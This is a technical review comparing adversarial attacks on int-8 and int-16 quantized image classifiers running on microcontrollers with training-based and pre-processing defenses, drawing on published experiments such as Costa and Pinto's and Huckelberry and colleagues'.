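# Defending quantized neural networks on microcontrollers against adversarial examples: training-based and input pre-processing defenses compared

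## Microcontrollers, integer networks and adversarial examples

Neural networks now run on microcontrollers, the cheap, low-power chips inside household appliances, toys and industrial sensors. These chips have one small processor core and typically a few hundred kilobytes to a few megabytes of memory, so developers convert the network from 32-bit floating-point numbers (float-32) to 8-bit or 16-bit integers (int-8 or int-16). This conversion is called quantization. The converted network is called a quantized network, and the float-32 original is called the full-precision network.

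An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, in a deliberately chosen way, to make a neural network misclassify it. Quantized networks are vulnerable to these inputs, as other neural networks are. Researchers have tried training-based defenses, which change the network's weights before it goes onto the chip, and pre-processing defenses, which clean each input on the chip before the network classifies it.

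### The hardware and its tasks

*TensorFlow Lite Micro* (David, Duke and colleagues, 2020) reports that a typical microcontroller costs less than a few dollars and draws a few milliwatts, while a phone or desktop processor draws watts. Larger microcontrollers have a few megabytes of flash, the permanent storage that holds the program and the network's weights, and at most a megabyte of SRAM, the working memory for inputs and intermediate results. Small ones have a few hundred kilobytes or less of flash and SRAM combined.

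Most of the evidence on defenses for this class of chip comes from *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024), which tested ten attacks and six defenses on three small image classifiers. The paper defines the class as Arm Cortex-M chips and comparable chips with the RISC-V instruction set. These usually have a single core and lack a memory management unit, the circuit that gives each program its own virtual address space, so they cannot run Linux or other Unix-like operating systems. Some have digital signal processing (DSP) instructions, which speed up arithmetic on streams of small integers, or a floating-point unit. Either makes a pre-processing defense easier to fit, but some chips have neither.

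Phones and graphics cards also run quantized networks, but with different rounding rules and much larger architectures. Costa and Pinto argue that these differences lead to different findings on microcontrollers than on those devices. Much of the literature on "quantized networks" does not specify which setting it covers.

The best-known task is keyword spotting, where the chip listens continuously for a wake word. The usual vision task is person detection. MLPerf Tiny, an industry benchmark for these chips, includes a person detector trained on Visual Wake Words (96×96 colour images, person or no person) and a classifier for CIFAR-10 (32×32 colour images in ten classes). Costa and Pinto used both and added a network that recognises coffee plant diseases.

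Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, cite smart doorbells and parking monitors as deployed examples and note that manufacturers often cannot update the firmware of such devices. An attacker who finds one reusable pattern, such as a sticker that hides a licence plate from a parking camera, could use it for years. Huckelberry and colleagues did not test such a sticker; they fed altered images into the chip electronically. Costa and Pinto also tested only digital changes.

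The standard software for running networks on these chips is TensorFlow Lite Micro. Google has renamed the TensorFlow Lite family LiteRT, according to *EdgeMark* (2025), but most papers keep the old name. A developer trains the network on an ordinary computer, converts it, and stores the result in the chip's read-only program memory. Google's documentation lists training on the device as unsupported, so any defense that works by retraining has to be applied before deployment.

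### How the integers represent real numbers

TensorFlow Lite Micro uses a format that Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, introduced:

real value = scale × (integer − zero-point)

The scale is the quantization step, the gap between two neighbouring values that the format can represent. The zero-point is the integer that represents the real number 0 exactly, which matters because convolutional layers pad the edges of an image with zeros. To convert a real number, the software divides it by the scale, rounds to the nearest integer, adds the zero-point and clips the result to the permitted range.

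Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* sets that range at −128 to 127 for activations (the values passed between layers) and −127 to 127 for weights, whose zero-point is always 0. All activations in one array share a scale, while the weights of a convolutional layer can have a separate scale for each output channel.

If an image's brightness values run from 0 to 1 and are quantized with a step of 1/255 (about 0.0039) and a zero-point of −128, a pixel of brightness 100/255 becomes the integer −28. If an attacker adds 0.0015 to that brightness, dividing by the step gives 100.4, which rounds back to 100, and the change disappears. If the attacker adds 0.0025 instead, the division gives 100.6, which rounds to 101. The pixel becomes −27, and the change grows from 0.0025 to 0.0039.

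The threshold is half a step, about 0.002, because rounding never moves a value further than that. Rounding erases small perturbations and enlarges somewhat bigger ones, an effect called quantization shift. With 16 bits, the same range has 65,536 levels and the step shrinks to roughly 0.000015, so both changes remain almost the same after rounding.

The chip rounds values in every layer as well as at the input. In each layer it multiplies 8-bit integers, adds up the products in a 32-bit integer, adds a 32-bit bias, rescales the total with an integer multiplication and a bit shift, and reduces the result to 8 bits. The network's output is therefore a step function of its input, which stays constant while an input value moves within one step and then jumps.

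There are two ways to obtain such a network. Post-training quantization converts a trained full-precision network without further training. The converter can read the range of the weights from the network but has to estimate the range of the activations, for which Google's *Post-training quantization* guide recommends around 100 to 500 sample inputs. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training. The weights stay in floating point so that training can adjust them by small amounts, but every forward pass rounds weights and activations as the chip will, so the weights adapt to the rounding error.

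Jacob and colleagues proposed the second method because they had found that simple conversion greatly reduced the accuracy of small networks. One cause was that all channels of a layer shared one scale, even though some had weights more than a hundred times larger than others. Per-channel scales remove this cause, which may partly explain why Costa and Pinto's networks lost so little accuracy with simple conversion. The clean accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network, the share of unmodified test images classified correctly, fell from 88.3% in float-32 to 87.5% in int-8, and the other two networks lost at most 0.3 percentage points.

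The label "int-16" can refer to different formats. Google's converter has an experimental 16-bit mode with 16-bit activations but 8-bit weights, whereas Costa and Pinto describe their format as 8 or 16 bits for both weights and activations.

### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make an image classifier fail by adding a hardly perceptible perturbation, computed by maximising the network's prediction error. The same perturbation often caused errors in a second network trained on different data. After more than a decade of attacks and defenses, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes the phenomenon in much the same way, with a network that labels one picture of a panda correctly but mislabels another that a person cannot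 distinguish from the first.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation of adversarial examples that needs only a weighted sum. Suppose an input has n values and the weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who raises each value with a positive weight by ε, and lowers each value with a negative weight by ε, shifts the sum by ε × m × n. Each value changes by only ε, but the total shift grows with the number of values. A 96×96 colour image has 27,648 values, so with an average weight magnitude of 0.01, changing each value by one 8-bit brightness level (1/255) shifts the sum by about 1.1.

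Goodfellow and colleagues also observed that a classifier should ignore any change too small for the sensor to record. Rounding the input to 8 bits enforces this, but it does not eliminate adversarial examples. Their demonstration on GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, used a perturbation the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

Four measures of distortion, the size of the change, are in common use:

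- L0 counts how many values changed.
- L1 adds up the absolute sizes of the changes.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares.
- L-infinity is the largest single change.

The L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity measures can rank the same two attacks in opposite orders. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Changing all of them by 1/255 gives an L0 of 3,072, an L1 of 12, an L2 of 0.22 and an L-infinity of 0.004. Changing a single value by 0.5 gives an L0 of 1 and 0.5 on the other three. The single change is far smaller by L0 and L1 but larger by L2 and L-infinity, so a distortion figure means little unless the measure is given with it.

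### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker knows everything about the network, including its architecture, weights and, if it is quantized, its scales and zero-points. A score-based attacker can only submit inputs and read the network's confidence in each class. A label-only attacker sees just the predicted class.

Papers use different names for these levels of access. Costa and Pinto, like Huckelberry and colleagues, call score-based access "gray-box" and label-only access "black-box". The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls both "black-box" and reserves "gray-box" for partial knowledge of the model, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already noted that authors use these words with several meanings. The terms "score-based" and "label-only" avoid this confusion.

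Label-only access is probably the most realistic of the three for a finished device. Huckelberry and colleagues assume an attacker who watches an output pin go high when the chip detects a person. Label-only attacks need many queries, often thousands for each adversarial example.

The staircase shape that quantization produces is a problem for white-box attacks because they rely on the gradient, which measures how the network's error responds to a tiny change in each input value. The derivative is zero on the flat part of a step and undefined at the jump. Costa and Pinto therefore computed their white-box examples on the full-precision network, rounded them, and applied them to the int-8 and int-16 versions. Their white-box results for quantized networks are thus results for transfer attacks, in which the attacker crafts an example on one network and uses it on another.

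They go further and argue that white-box attacks cannot target TensorFlow Lite Micro networks directly, because no exact gradient exists. But an approximate gradient might be enough. Quantization-aware training already relies on one, the straight-through estimator, which treats the derivative of rounding as 1. An attacker who has the model file could presumably rebuild the network in floating point with simulated rounding and use the same approximate gradient to modify the input.

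### The attacks

Eight attacks recur in the literature on these networks. In most of the experiments, an attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, computes the gradient once and moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the error: x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, if a step goes beyond the permitted distance from the original, pulls the result back within it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from many random points near the image and found that the runs ended at similar error levels. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based methods would not do much better.

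DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear around the current input, steps to the nearest decision boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. *DeepFool* (2015) states that the method is not guaranteed to find the smallest possible change, but in practice its perturbations are very small. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a weighted sum of the distortion and a term that falls as the network comes closer to misclassifying. AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no manual tuning: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an improved relative of DeepFool, and the Square attack.

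Square needs only the classifier's scores. It adds a random square patch to the image, keeps the patch if the classifier's error rises, and tries smaller patches over time. Boundary and GeoDA need only the predicted labels. Boundary starts from a heavily distorted input that the network already misclassifies, then takes random steps along the decision boundary towards the original image. GeoDA finds a point on the boundary by binary search, approximates the boundary there by a flat surface, and moves the image straight across it.

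| Attack | Access | Distortion measure | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | white-box | L-infinity | most damage within a fixed limit |
| PGD | white-box | L-infinity, L2 | most damage within a fixed limit |
| AutoAttack | white-box | L1, L2, L-infinity | most damage within a fixed limit |
| Square | scores | L2, L-infinity | most damage within a fixed limit |
| DeepFool | white-box | L2 | smallest change that works |
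| Carlini-Wagner | white-box | L0, L2, L-infinity | smallest change that works |
| Boundary | label only | L2 | smallest change that works |
| GeoDA | label only | L2 | smallest change that works |

### Fixed limits and smallest distortions

How to read a score depends on the last column of the table. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two definitions of robustness, one for each aim. The first is the worst error an attacker can cause within a distance ε, averaged over the test inputs. The second is the average distance from a test input to its nearest adversarial example.

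For an attack with a fixed limit, the relevant measure is adversarial accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that the network still classifies correctly. Two adversarial accuracies are comparable only if they use the same distortion measure and limit. Huckelberry and colleagues, for instance, used an L-infinity limit of 8/255, a common choice for images. This limit equals eight quantization steps in the pixel example above, so rounding the input cannot erase a perturbation that uses the whole limit.

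For an attack that searches for the smallest distortion, adversarial accuracy mostly measures whether the search succeeded. The L2 form of Carlini-Wagner reduced the accuracy of Costa and Pinto's full-precision CIFAR-10 network to 0%, with an average L2 distortion of 0.08. With no cap on the distortion, a working attack should bring the accuracy of nearly any network close to zero, defended or not. The average distortion is more informative, and a good defense would increase it.

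A small distortion can also mean that the attack failed. The Boundary attack produced no adversarial examples against the full-precision person detector, whose accuracy stayed at its clean value of 91.3%. Without the accuracy figure, a reader would take the average L2 distortion of 0.02 as a sign that the network was extremely fragile.

Smallest-distortion examples lie just across the decision boundary of the network the attacker made them on. When the attacker transfers them to another network, a slightly different boundary or a little rounding can put them back on the correct side. A low transfer success rate for these examples is therefore weak evidence that the receiving network is robust.

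Errors in measuring robustness mostly make a network look safer than it is. Nobody can compute the true worst case for a network of realistic size, so every published score depends on the attack the researchers ran, which may be weak or badly tuned.

### Two families of defense, and attacks that adapt to them

Training-based defenses do not change the deployed program or add computation when it classifies an input. The main one is adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data. Defensive distillation trains the network on the softened class probabilities of an earlier network, to make it less sensitive to small changes in the input.

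Pre-processing defenses leave the weights unchanged but add computation to every classification. Feature squeezing reduces the number of brightness levels and smooths the image to try to remove the perturbation. Purification runs the image through a generative model, a second network that has learned what ordinary training images look like, and passes the reconstruction to the classifier.

Any of these defenses can appear to work because it makes gradients useless to an attacker searching for adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist nearby, and an attacker can find them with another method. A quantized network masks gradients to some extent even without a defense.

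The remedy is to test with an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defense and aims at the whole defended system. Against feature squeezing, the tester searches for perturbations that survive the squeezing. If a defense includes a step with no usable gradient, the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation of that step when computing gradients, a technique that has defeated several published defenses. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks of very limited use. A later study cited by NIST supports this view, since it got around 13 existing defenses by designing an attack for each.

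Costa and Pinto ran new attacks on the retrained networks, but they tested the pre-processing defenses, feature squeezing and purification, on adversarial examples made for the undefended networks, on the grounds that these defenses are known to mask gradients.

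## How much protection quantization gives by itself

Converting a network to int-8 makes many standard attacks fail, but mostly for reasons an attacker can get around. An undefended int-8 network is nearly as easy to fool as its full-precision original if the attack changes most input values by about a full quantization step and pushes the input well past the decision boundary.

### The undefended networks

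Costa and Pinto started from three trained full-precision networks: a small residual network for CIFAR-10 and two compact convolutional networks, one for person detection and one for coffee plant diseases. The coffee dataset has only 1,747 images in four classes. They converted each network to int-16 and int-8 by post-training quantization, which gave nine networks to compare, including the originals.

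Their ten attacks are PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, AutoAttack, Square, Boundary, GeoDA, JSMA, EAD and ZOO. JSMA changes the input values that most influence the output. EAD is a Carlini-Wagner variant that also keeps the L1 distortion small, and ZOO is a Carlini-Wagner variant for an attacker who sees only the network's scores.

The four attacks that need only a network's scores or labels ran directly against each version of each network. The transfer attacks used examples that all ten attacks crafted on the full-precision networks.

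They aimed to tune each attack until it pushed the full-precision network's accuracy below random guessing (10% for CIFAR-10, 50% for person detection, 25% for coffee), then reused the same settings on the integer versions. Some attacks failed to do this. ZOO, for example, left the full-precision coffee network at 92.0%. Because the settings were reused, no attack got extra iterations or a larger limit to make up for the rounding, so the direct results probably overstate how robust the quantized networks are.

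The adversarial accuracies for CIFAR-10 were as follows. The last column gives the int-8 network's accuracy on examples crafted on the full-precision network.

| Attack | float-32, direct | int-16, direct | int-8, direct | int-8, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 24.7% | 72.0% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square (L2) | 47.3% | 46.6% | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| Square (L-infinity) | 6.1% | 16.4% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
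| Boundary | 7.7% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | 11.0% | 22.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |

ZOO and Square did much worse against the int-8 network than against the full-precision one, while Boundary and GeoDA did about as well against both. With transferred examples, Boundary and GeoDA lost more effectiveness than ZOO and Square. Costa and Pinto attribute these results to gradient masking, a larger distance to the decision boundary, quantization shift and gradient misalignment.

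### Gradient masking

ZOO estimates the gradient one input value at a time. It runs the network with the value raised by a small amount h and again with it lowered by h, then divides the difference between the two outputs by 2h. If both inputs fall on the same flat part of the staircase, the outputs are equal and the estimate is zero. If a jump lies between them, the outputs differ by much more than h and the estimate becomes very large.

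Costa and Pinto estimated gradients in this way for the three CIFAR-10 networks and counted the zeros. Zeros made up 70.2% of the entries in float-32, 72.7% in int-16 and 88.2% in int-8. The share of nonzero entries, which an attack can use, therefore fell from 29.8% in float-32 to 11.8% in int-8. When ZOO attacked the int-8 network directly, it changed nothing, and accuracy stayed at its clean value of 87.5%. But the examples that ZOO had made on the float-32 network reduced the int-8 network's accuracy to 39.6%.

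Square does not use gradients, but it has a similar problem because it keeps a random patch only if the classifier's error rises. Its L-infinity limit was 0.015, almost four quantization steps, so rounding the input could not have erased the patches. The coarse output may have hindered the attack instead. An int-8 network's confidence can take at most 256 values, so a patch can move the network towards a mistake without changing the output score. The int-8 network kept 82.3% accuracy under direct attack but only 29.9% on transferred examples, so the direct search failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

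Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) had already found the same pattern at much lower precision in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*. They trained networks with 1-bit to 4-bit weights and activations on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. Their 2-bit CIFAR-10 network had 83% accuracy under the ZOO attack but 6% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which computed its gradients with the straight-through estimator. The full-precision network had 3% accuracy under Carlini-Wagner.

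ZOO reduced all the networks with rounded weights but floating-point activations to 0% accuracy, so the masking comes from rounding the activations. Another attack, SPSA, estimates the gradient from random changes to all input values at once and works better on a jagged loss surface. It reduced the fully quantized 2-bit, 3-bit and 4-bit CIFAR-10 networks to 0% accuracy.

The 1-bit network withstood FGSM better than the full-precision network, with 66% accuracy compared with 12%. But its accuracy fell to 11% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, and on clean inputs it reached only 79%, compared with 89% for the full-precision network.

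These results count against Costa and Pinto's view that white-box attacks cannot target networks in the TensorFlow Lite Micro format. An approximate gradient was good enough to attack 2-bit networks, which have far coarser quantization steps than int-8 ones. Bernhard and colleagues had an advantage, because they trained their networks with the same approximation that they used in the attack. Whether the attack works as well after post-training quantization is an open question, but there is no obvious reason why it should not.

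### Distance to the decision boundary

Boundary and GeoDA need only predicted labels, so coarse scores do not hinder them. They fooled the int-8 networks about as often as the full-precision ones, but with larger changes to the input. Boundary's average L2 distortion rose from 0.19 in float-32 to 1.38 in int-8 on CIFAR-10, and from 7.15 to 25.56 on the coffee images. Costa and Pinto conclude that inputs lie farther from the decision boundary in lower-precision networks.

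However, the distortion that an attack needs is only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and another result in the same paper gives a much tighter limit. AutoAttack reduced the int-8 network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.5% to 9.8% while changing each input value by at most 0.004, just over one step of 1/255. The original images already have 8-bit values, so after rounding no value can have moved by more than one step. The L2 distortion across an image's 3,072 values is therefore at most √3,072 / 255, or about 0.22.

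So nearly nine in ten of the images that the int-8 network classified correctly had an adversarial example within a distance of 0.22, less than a sixth of Boundary's average. Quantization may still have increased the true distance to the nearest adversarial example somewhat, since DeepFool's average on the full-precision network was 0.08. But most of the sevenfold increase measured with Boundary probably arose because the quantized network's output changes in steps, which makes the attack's search harder.

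Costa and Pinto also cite a theoretical argument. Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, modelled the input space as a cube that the network cuts into equal simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three). They set the length of the edges to √n × 2^(−q), where n is the number of input values and q the number of bits per weight, and assumed that the inputs spread evenly inside each simplex. The average distance from an input to the nearest face is then roughly the volume of the simplex divided by its surface area, which works out as:

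average distance ≈ 1 / (2^(q + 1/2) × n^(3/2))

In the formula, each additional weight bit halves the distance. Costa and Pinto describe this as a mathematical proof that lower precision increases the distance. That seems too strong, because the formula describes how finely the weights could divide the space, and a trained network doesn't have to divide it that finely. For 28×28 images of handwritten digits and 8-bit weights, the formula gives about 0.0000001. Gorsline and colleagues treat the resulting accuracy estimate as a worst case, and their networks did much better. They also saw little change in accuracy beyond 10 bits, whereas in the formula the distance keeps halving.

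### Quantization shift and the size of a step

Rounding can erase or enlarge an attack's changes, depending on their size relative to a quantization step. Dividing the L2 distortion by the square root of the number of input values gives an estimate of that size, the root-mean-square change, which is a kind of average change per value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the divisor is 55.4.

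- DeepFool: 0.08 / 55.4 = 0.0014, or about 0.4 steps of 1/255.
- Carlini-Wagner (L-infinity): 0.26 / 55.4 = 0.0047, or about 1.2 steps.

The int-8 network still classified 78.4% of the DeepFool examples correctly, but only 5.6% of the Carlini-Wagner ones. The table below shows the results of the same calculation for other attacks, again with examples crafted on the full-precision CIFAR-10 network. The last three columns are adversarial accuracies.

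| Attack | L2 distortion | Average change in int-8 steps | float-32 | int-16 | int-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.08 | 0.4 | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2) | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 75.7% |
| EAD | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.0% | 36.7% | 68.7% |
| AutoAttack | 0.17 | 0.8 | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| Boundary | 0.19 | 0.9 | 7.7% | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L-infinity) | 0.26 | 1.2 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |
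| Square (L-infinity) | 0.65 | 3.0 | 6.1% | 37.4% | 29.9% |
| JSMA | 0.73 | 3.4 | 0.0% | 22.4% | 34.0% |
| GeoDA | 0.77 | 3.5 | 11.0% | 66.3% | 66.2% |

The three attacks whose perturbations average 0.4 quantization steps mostly fail on the int-8 model. The person detector shows the same contrast. DeepFool's perturbations average 0.3 steps and leave the int-8 version with 69.9% accuracy, while those of the L-infinity form of Carlini-Wagner average 1.2 steps and leave it with 3.3%.

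But the size of a step explains only some of the results in the table. GeoDA's changes average 3.5 steps, so rounding the input hardly affects them, yet the int-8 network still classifies 66.2% of GeoDA's examples correctly. Boundary's changes are larger on average than AutoAttack's, but its examples transfer far worse.

The int-16 column helps separate the effect of input rounding from other causes. An int-16 step is 257 times smaller than an int-8 step, so DeepFool's average change spans roughly 95 int-16 steps and survives rounding. Even so, the int-16 network classified 46.1% of the DeepFool examples correctly, compared with 6.6% for the full-precision network. More than half of the effectiveness DeepFool lost between float-32 and int-8 was therefore already lost at int-16, where input rounding is too fine to matter.

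A likely reason is that smallest-distortion examples lie just across the decision boundary, and rounding the weights moves that boundary slightly, which can put them back on the correct side. Costa and Pinto set DeepFool to extend its perturbation by only 0.8% to carry the image across. Examples from Boundary and GeoDA are fragile for the same reason, as are those from Square, which stops as soon as the label changes.

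AutoAttack's two versions of PGD instead raise the error as much as they can within the limit. AutoAttack's average absolute change, calculated from the L1 distortion, is also 0.8 steps. The two averages can only agree if nearly all the changes are about the same size, in this case about 0.8 steps, which rounds to a full step.

The average is not very informative for JSMA, because the attack puts most of its distortion into a few values. Its largest single change was 0.20, or about 51 steps.

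An attacker can also make a smallest-distortion attack less fragile by requiring the network to misclassify each example more confidently. Bernhard and colleagues did this with the confidence setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Their examples transferred better between full-precision and quantized networks but had larger distortions. The exception was the 1-bit network, where it was difficult to produce a confident misclassification with a small change.

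*Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) compared the activations of 128 clean CIFAR-10 images with those of their attacked versions after the first convolutional layer. Rounding the activations to 3 bits reduced the relative difference when the attack changed each pixel by only one or two brightness levels, but increased it when the change exceeded three levels. The difference also grew from layer to layer. A perturbation that is tiny in the image can therefore exceed half a quantization step deeper in the network, where rounding enlarges it further.

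### Gradient misalignment

If the gradients of the full-precision and quantized networks point in different directions, a change that misleads one network may have little effect on the other. Costa and Pinto compared the gradients' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity between the gradients of the full-precision network and those of either integer version was 0.00 for CIFAR-10 and person detection but 0.99 for the coffee network. Bernhard and colleagues also found values close to 0 between full-precision and 1-bit to 4-bit CIFAR-10 networks.

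The DeepFool results fit this explanation well. The int-16 coffee network had 8.0% accuracy on DeepFool's examples, while the int-16 CIFAR-10 and person-detection networks had 46.1% and 49.9%.

The zero for int-16 is hard to believe, though. AutoAttack relies largely on the full-precision gradient, and its examples left the int-16 CIFAR-10 network at 8.0% accuracy, close to the full-precision network's 7.1%. If the gradients were at right angles, small steps along one should barely raise the error of the other network. Costa and Pinto had to convert the integer networks back to floating point to compute the gradients, and an error in that conversion could account for the zeros, since rounding weights to 16 bits should hardly change them. The case for misalignment is stronger at 1 to 4 bits, where rounding changes the network much more.

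### Attacking through a copied network

Costa and Pinto's transfer attacks assume that the attacker has the full-precision original. Huckelberry and colleagues tested an attacker who has only the finished device and sees only its predicted labels. They attacked in two stages:

1. They submitted 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to the int-8 network, recorded the labels, and used these to train a surrogate, a full-precision network that imitates the target. The surrogate was a ResNet-50, much larger than the target, which had already learned from a general image collection. It agreed with the target on 82.7% of inputs.
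2. They ran PGD and FGSM on the surrogate with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, and applied the results for 1,000 test images to the target.

PGD cut the accuracy of the int-8 CIFAR-10 network from 85.3% to 38.0%. The attacker needs to make the 50,000 queries only once, and Huckelberry and colleagues calculate that they take half an hour on the fastest of three microcontroller boards and 3.4 hours on the slowest. Running the L-infinity version of Square with Costa and Pinto's settings would take 9.3 to 67.8 hours. The attacker also needs images similar to the network's training images and a way to feed them into the chip in place of the camera signal.

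Huckelberry and colleagues conclude that their attack exploits a weakness specific to quantized hardware. But they ran it on full-precision networks too, and the results are nearly the same:

| Network and attack | int-8, before and after | float-32, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 85.3% to 38.0% | 84.8% to 40.2% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 85.3% to 50.0% | 84.8% to 51.1% |
| Person detection, PGD | 86.1% to 75.7% | 86.5% to 74.4% |
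| Person detection, FGSM | 86.1% to 73.4% | 86.5% to 75.5% |

On CIFAR-10, PGD lowered the int-8 network's accuracy by 47.3 percentage points and the full-precision network's by 44.6. On person detection, PGD lowered the full-precision network's accuracy slightly more than the int-8 network's. Huckelberry and colleagues attribute the small differences in person detection to randomness in the attack.

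Their comparison of attacks is evidence that quantization hampers ZOO and Square. They use it to argue for a hardware-specific weakness, but it does not reveal a new weakness in quantized networks. On the int-8 CIFAR-10 network, the surrogate attack with PGD beats ZOO and both versions of Square. On the full-precision network, it narrowly beats the L2 version of Square but loses to ZOO and the L-infinity version. The surrogate attack performs about equally on both networks, so the ranking changes because ZOO and Square do worse on int-8, as one would expect from gradient masking.

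The comparison also mixes attacks with different limits on how much they can change the input. Huckelberry and colleagues took the figures for the other attacks from Costa and Pinto, who allowed the L-infinity version of Square to change each value by up to 0.015, about half of 8/255. The L2 version had no per-value limit and changed some values by 0.22. The target networks differed slightly as well, with clean int-8 accuracies of 85.3% and 87.5%. The size of the reported advantage over Square is therefore unclear.

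The experiment shows that an attacker with access only to labels can, with modest effort, more than halve the accuracy of an int-8 network. It also qualifies the finding that adversarial examples transfer poorly to quantized networks. When the perturbation limit is eight steps, rounding the input cannot remove the perturbation, and PGD continues past the decision boundary.

Having the full-precision original helps the attacker far more than quantization helps the defender. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of Costa and Pinto's int-8 network to 9.8% with changes of one step, while the surrogate attack left a similar network at 38.0% with changes of up to eight steps. A developer who deploys a publicly available network, such as a benchmark model, gives attackers this advantage.

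### Why earlier papers disagreed

Before 2024, some papers reported that quantization makes networks less robust, others that it makes them more robust, and others that it does neither. Lin and colleagues found that it clearly reduced robustness. Their full-precision CIFAR-10 network, which is large by microcontroller standards, had 94.8% accuracy on clean images and 39.3% under an FGSM attack at 8/255. The 5-bit version had almost the same clean accuracy, 94.7%, but only 30.2% under attack, and the 4-bit version fell to 19.0% under attack. They then proposed a training method that keeps the network from amplifying perturbations.

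Duncan and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, reached the opposite conclusion for int-8 networks in the TensorFlow Lite format. Costa and Pinto report that Duncan and colleagues found quantization increases robustness by removing small perturbations, but amplifies those above some threshold.

Costa and Pinto attribute the contradiction largely to differences in the target devices' quantization rules. Bit width and attack strength seem to be more direct causes. Over the same range of values, 5-bit activations have steps about eight times as large as 8-bit ones, so rounding introduces more error even without an attack. A perturbation of 8/255 is also in the range where Lin and colleagues found that rounding increases the difference between clean and attacked activations.

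This cannot explain why Bernhard and colleagues disagreed with Lin and colleagues, since both applied FGSM to low-precision CIFAR-10 networks with a perturbation limit of about 0.03. Their 4-bit networks also had nearly the same adversarial accuracy, 18% and 19.0%. But their full-precision networks scored 12% in one paper and 39.3% in the other, so quantizing to 4 bits appeared to raise accuracy slightly in the first case and lower it sharply in the second.

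FGSM is a poor basis for either conclusion because it takes only one step, and a network can score well against it without being robust. When Bernhard and colleagues repeated FGSM in many small steps, accuracy fell to 7% for the full-precision network and 6% for the 2-bit and 4-bit versions.

Gorsline and colleagues found that using fewer bits can help or hurt robustness, depending on the strength of the attack. They trained small networks on handwritten digits with weights of 1 to 10 bits and attacked them with FGSM. Networks with more bits did better below a strength of about 0.01, and those with fewer bits did better above it. The paper calls this crossover the critical attack strength. It was about 0.125 for a toy problem with two interlocking spirals, so it depends heavily on the task.

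Duncan and colleagues found the reverse, that quantization helped against small perturbations and hurt against large ones. The results probably differ because Gorsline and colleagues rounded only the weights. Without rounding of inputs and activations, nothing erases a small perturbation, so the more precise network does better under a weak attack because its clean accuracy is higher. The apparent gain Gorsline and colleagues saw under stronger attacks may not be real. They suggest that gradient masking may explain why networks with the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero, held up best, especially with 1-bit weights. When Bernhard and colleagues rounded only the weights and used stronger attacks, they found no gain in robustness at any width from 1 to 4 bits.

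## Adversarial training before quantization

Adversarial training adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data. Costa and Pinto retrained their networks this way in float-32 and then converted them to integers. On CIFAR-10, this raised the int-8 network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 9.8% to 73.2% and lowered its clean accuracy from 87.5% to 81.8%. A variant called ensemble adversarial training gave almost no protection.

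### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss L(θ, x, y), a measure of how wrong the network is about an input x with the correct label y. Mądry and colleagues proposed minimising the loss at the worst input near x instead:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. With an L-infinity limit of ε, it contains every δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. If the loss is small for every δ in S, no permitted perturbation can fool the network, whichever algorithm the attacker uses.

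Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD) to approximate the inner maximum, the highest loss that an allowed perturbation can cause. PGD gives only a lower bound on that loss, so withstanding PGD doesn't prove that a network is robust. Their best CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks they tried and more than 64% against transfer attacks.

### The training loop

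PGD adversarial training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the limit ε.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and move every input value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. If a value is now more than ε from the original, pull it back to the limit.
4. Repeat step 3 a fixed number of times.
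5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked images, and update the weights to lower that loss.
6. Draw the next batch and attack it using the updated weights.

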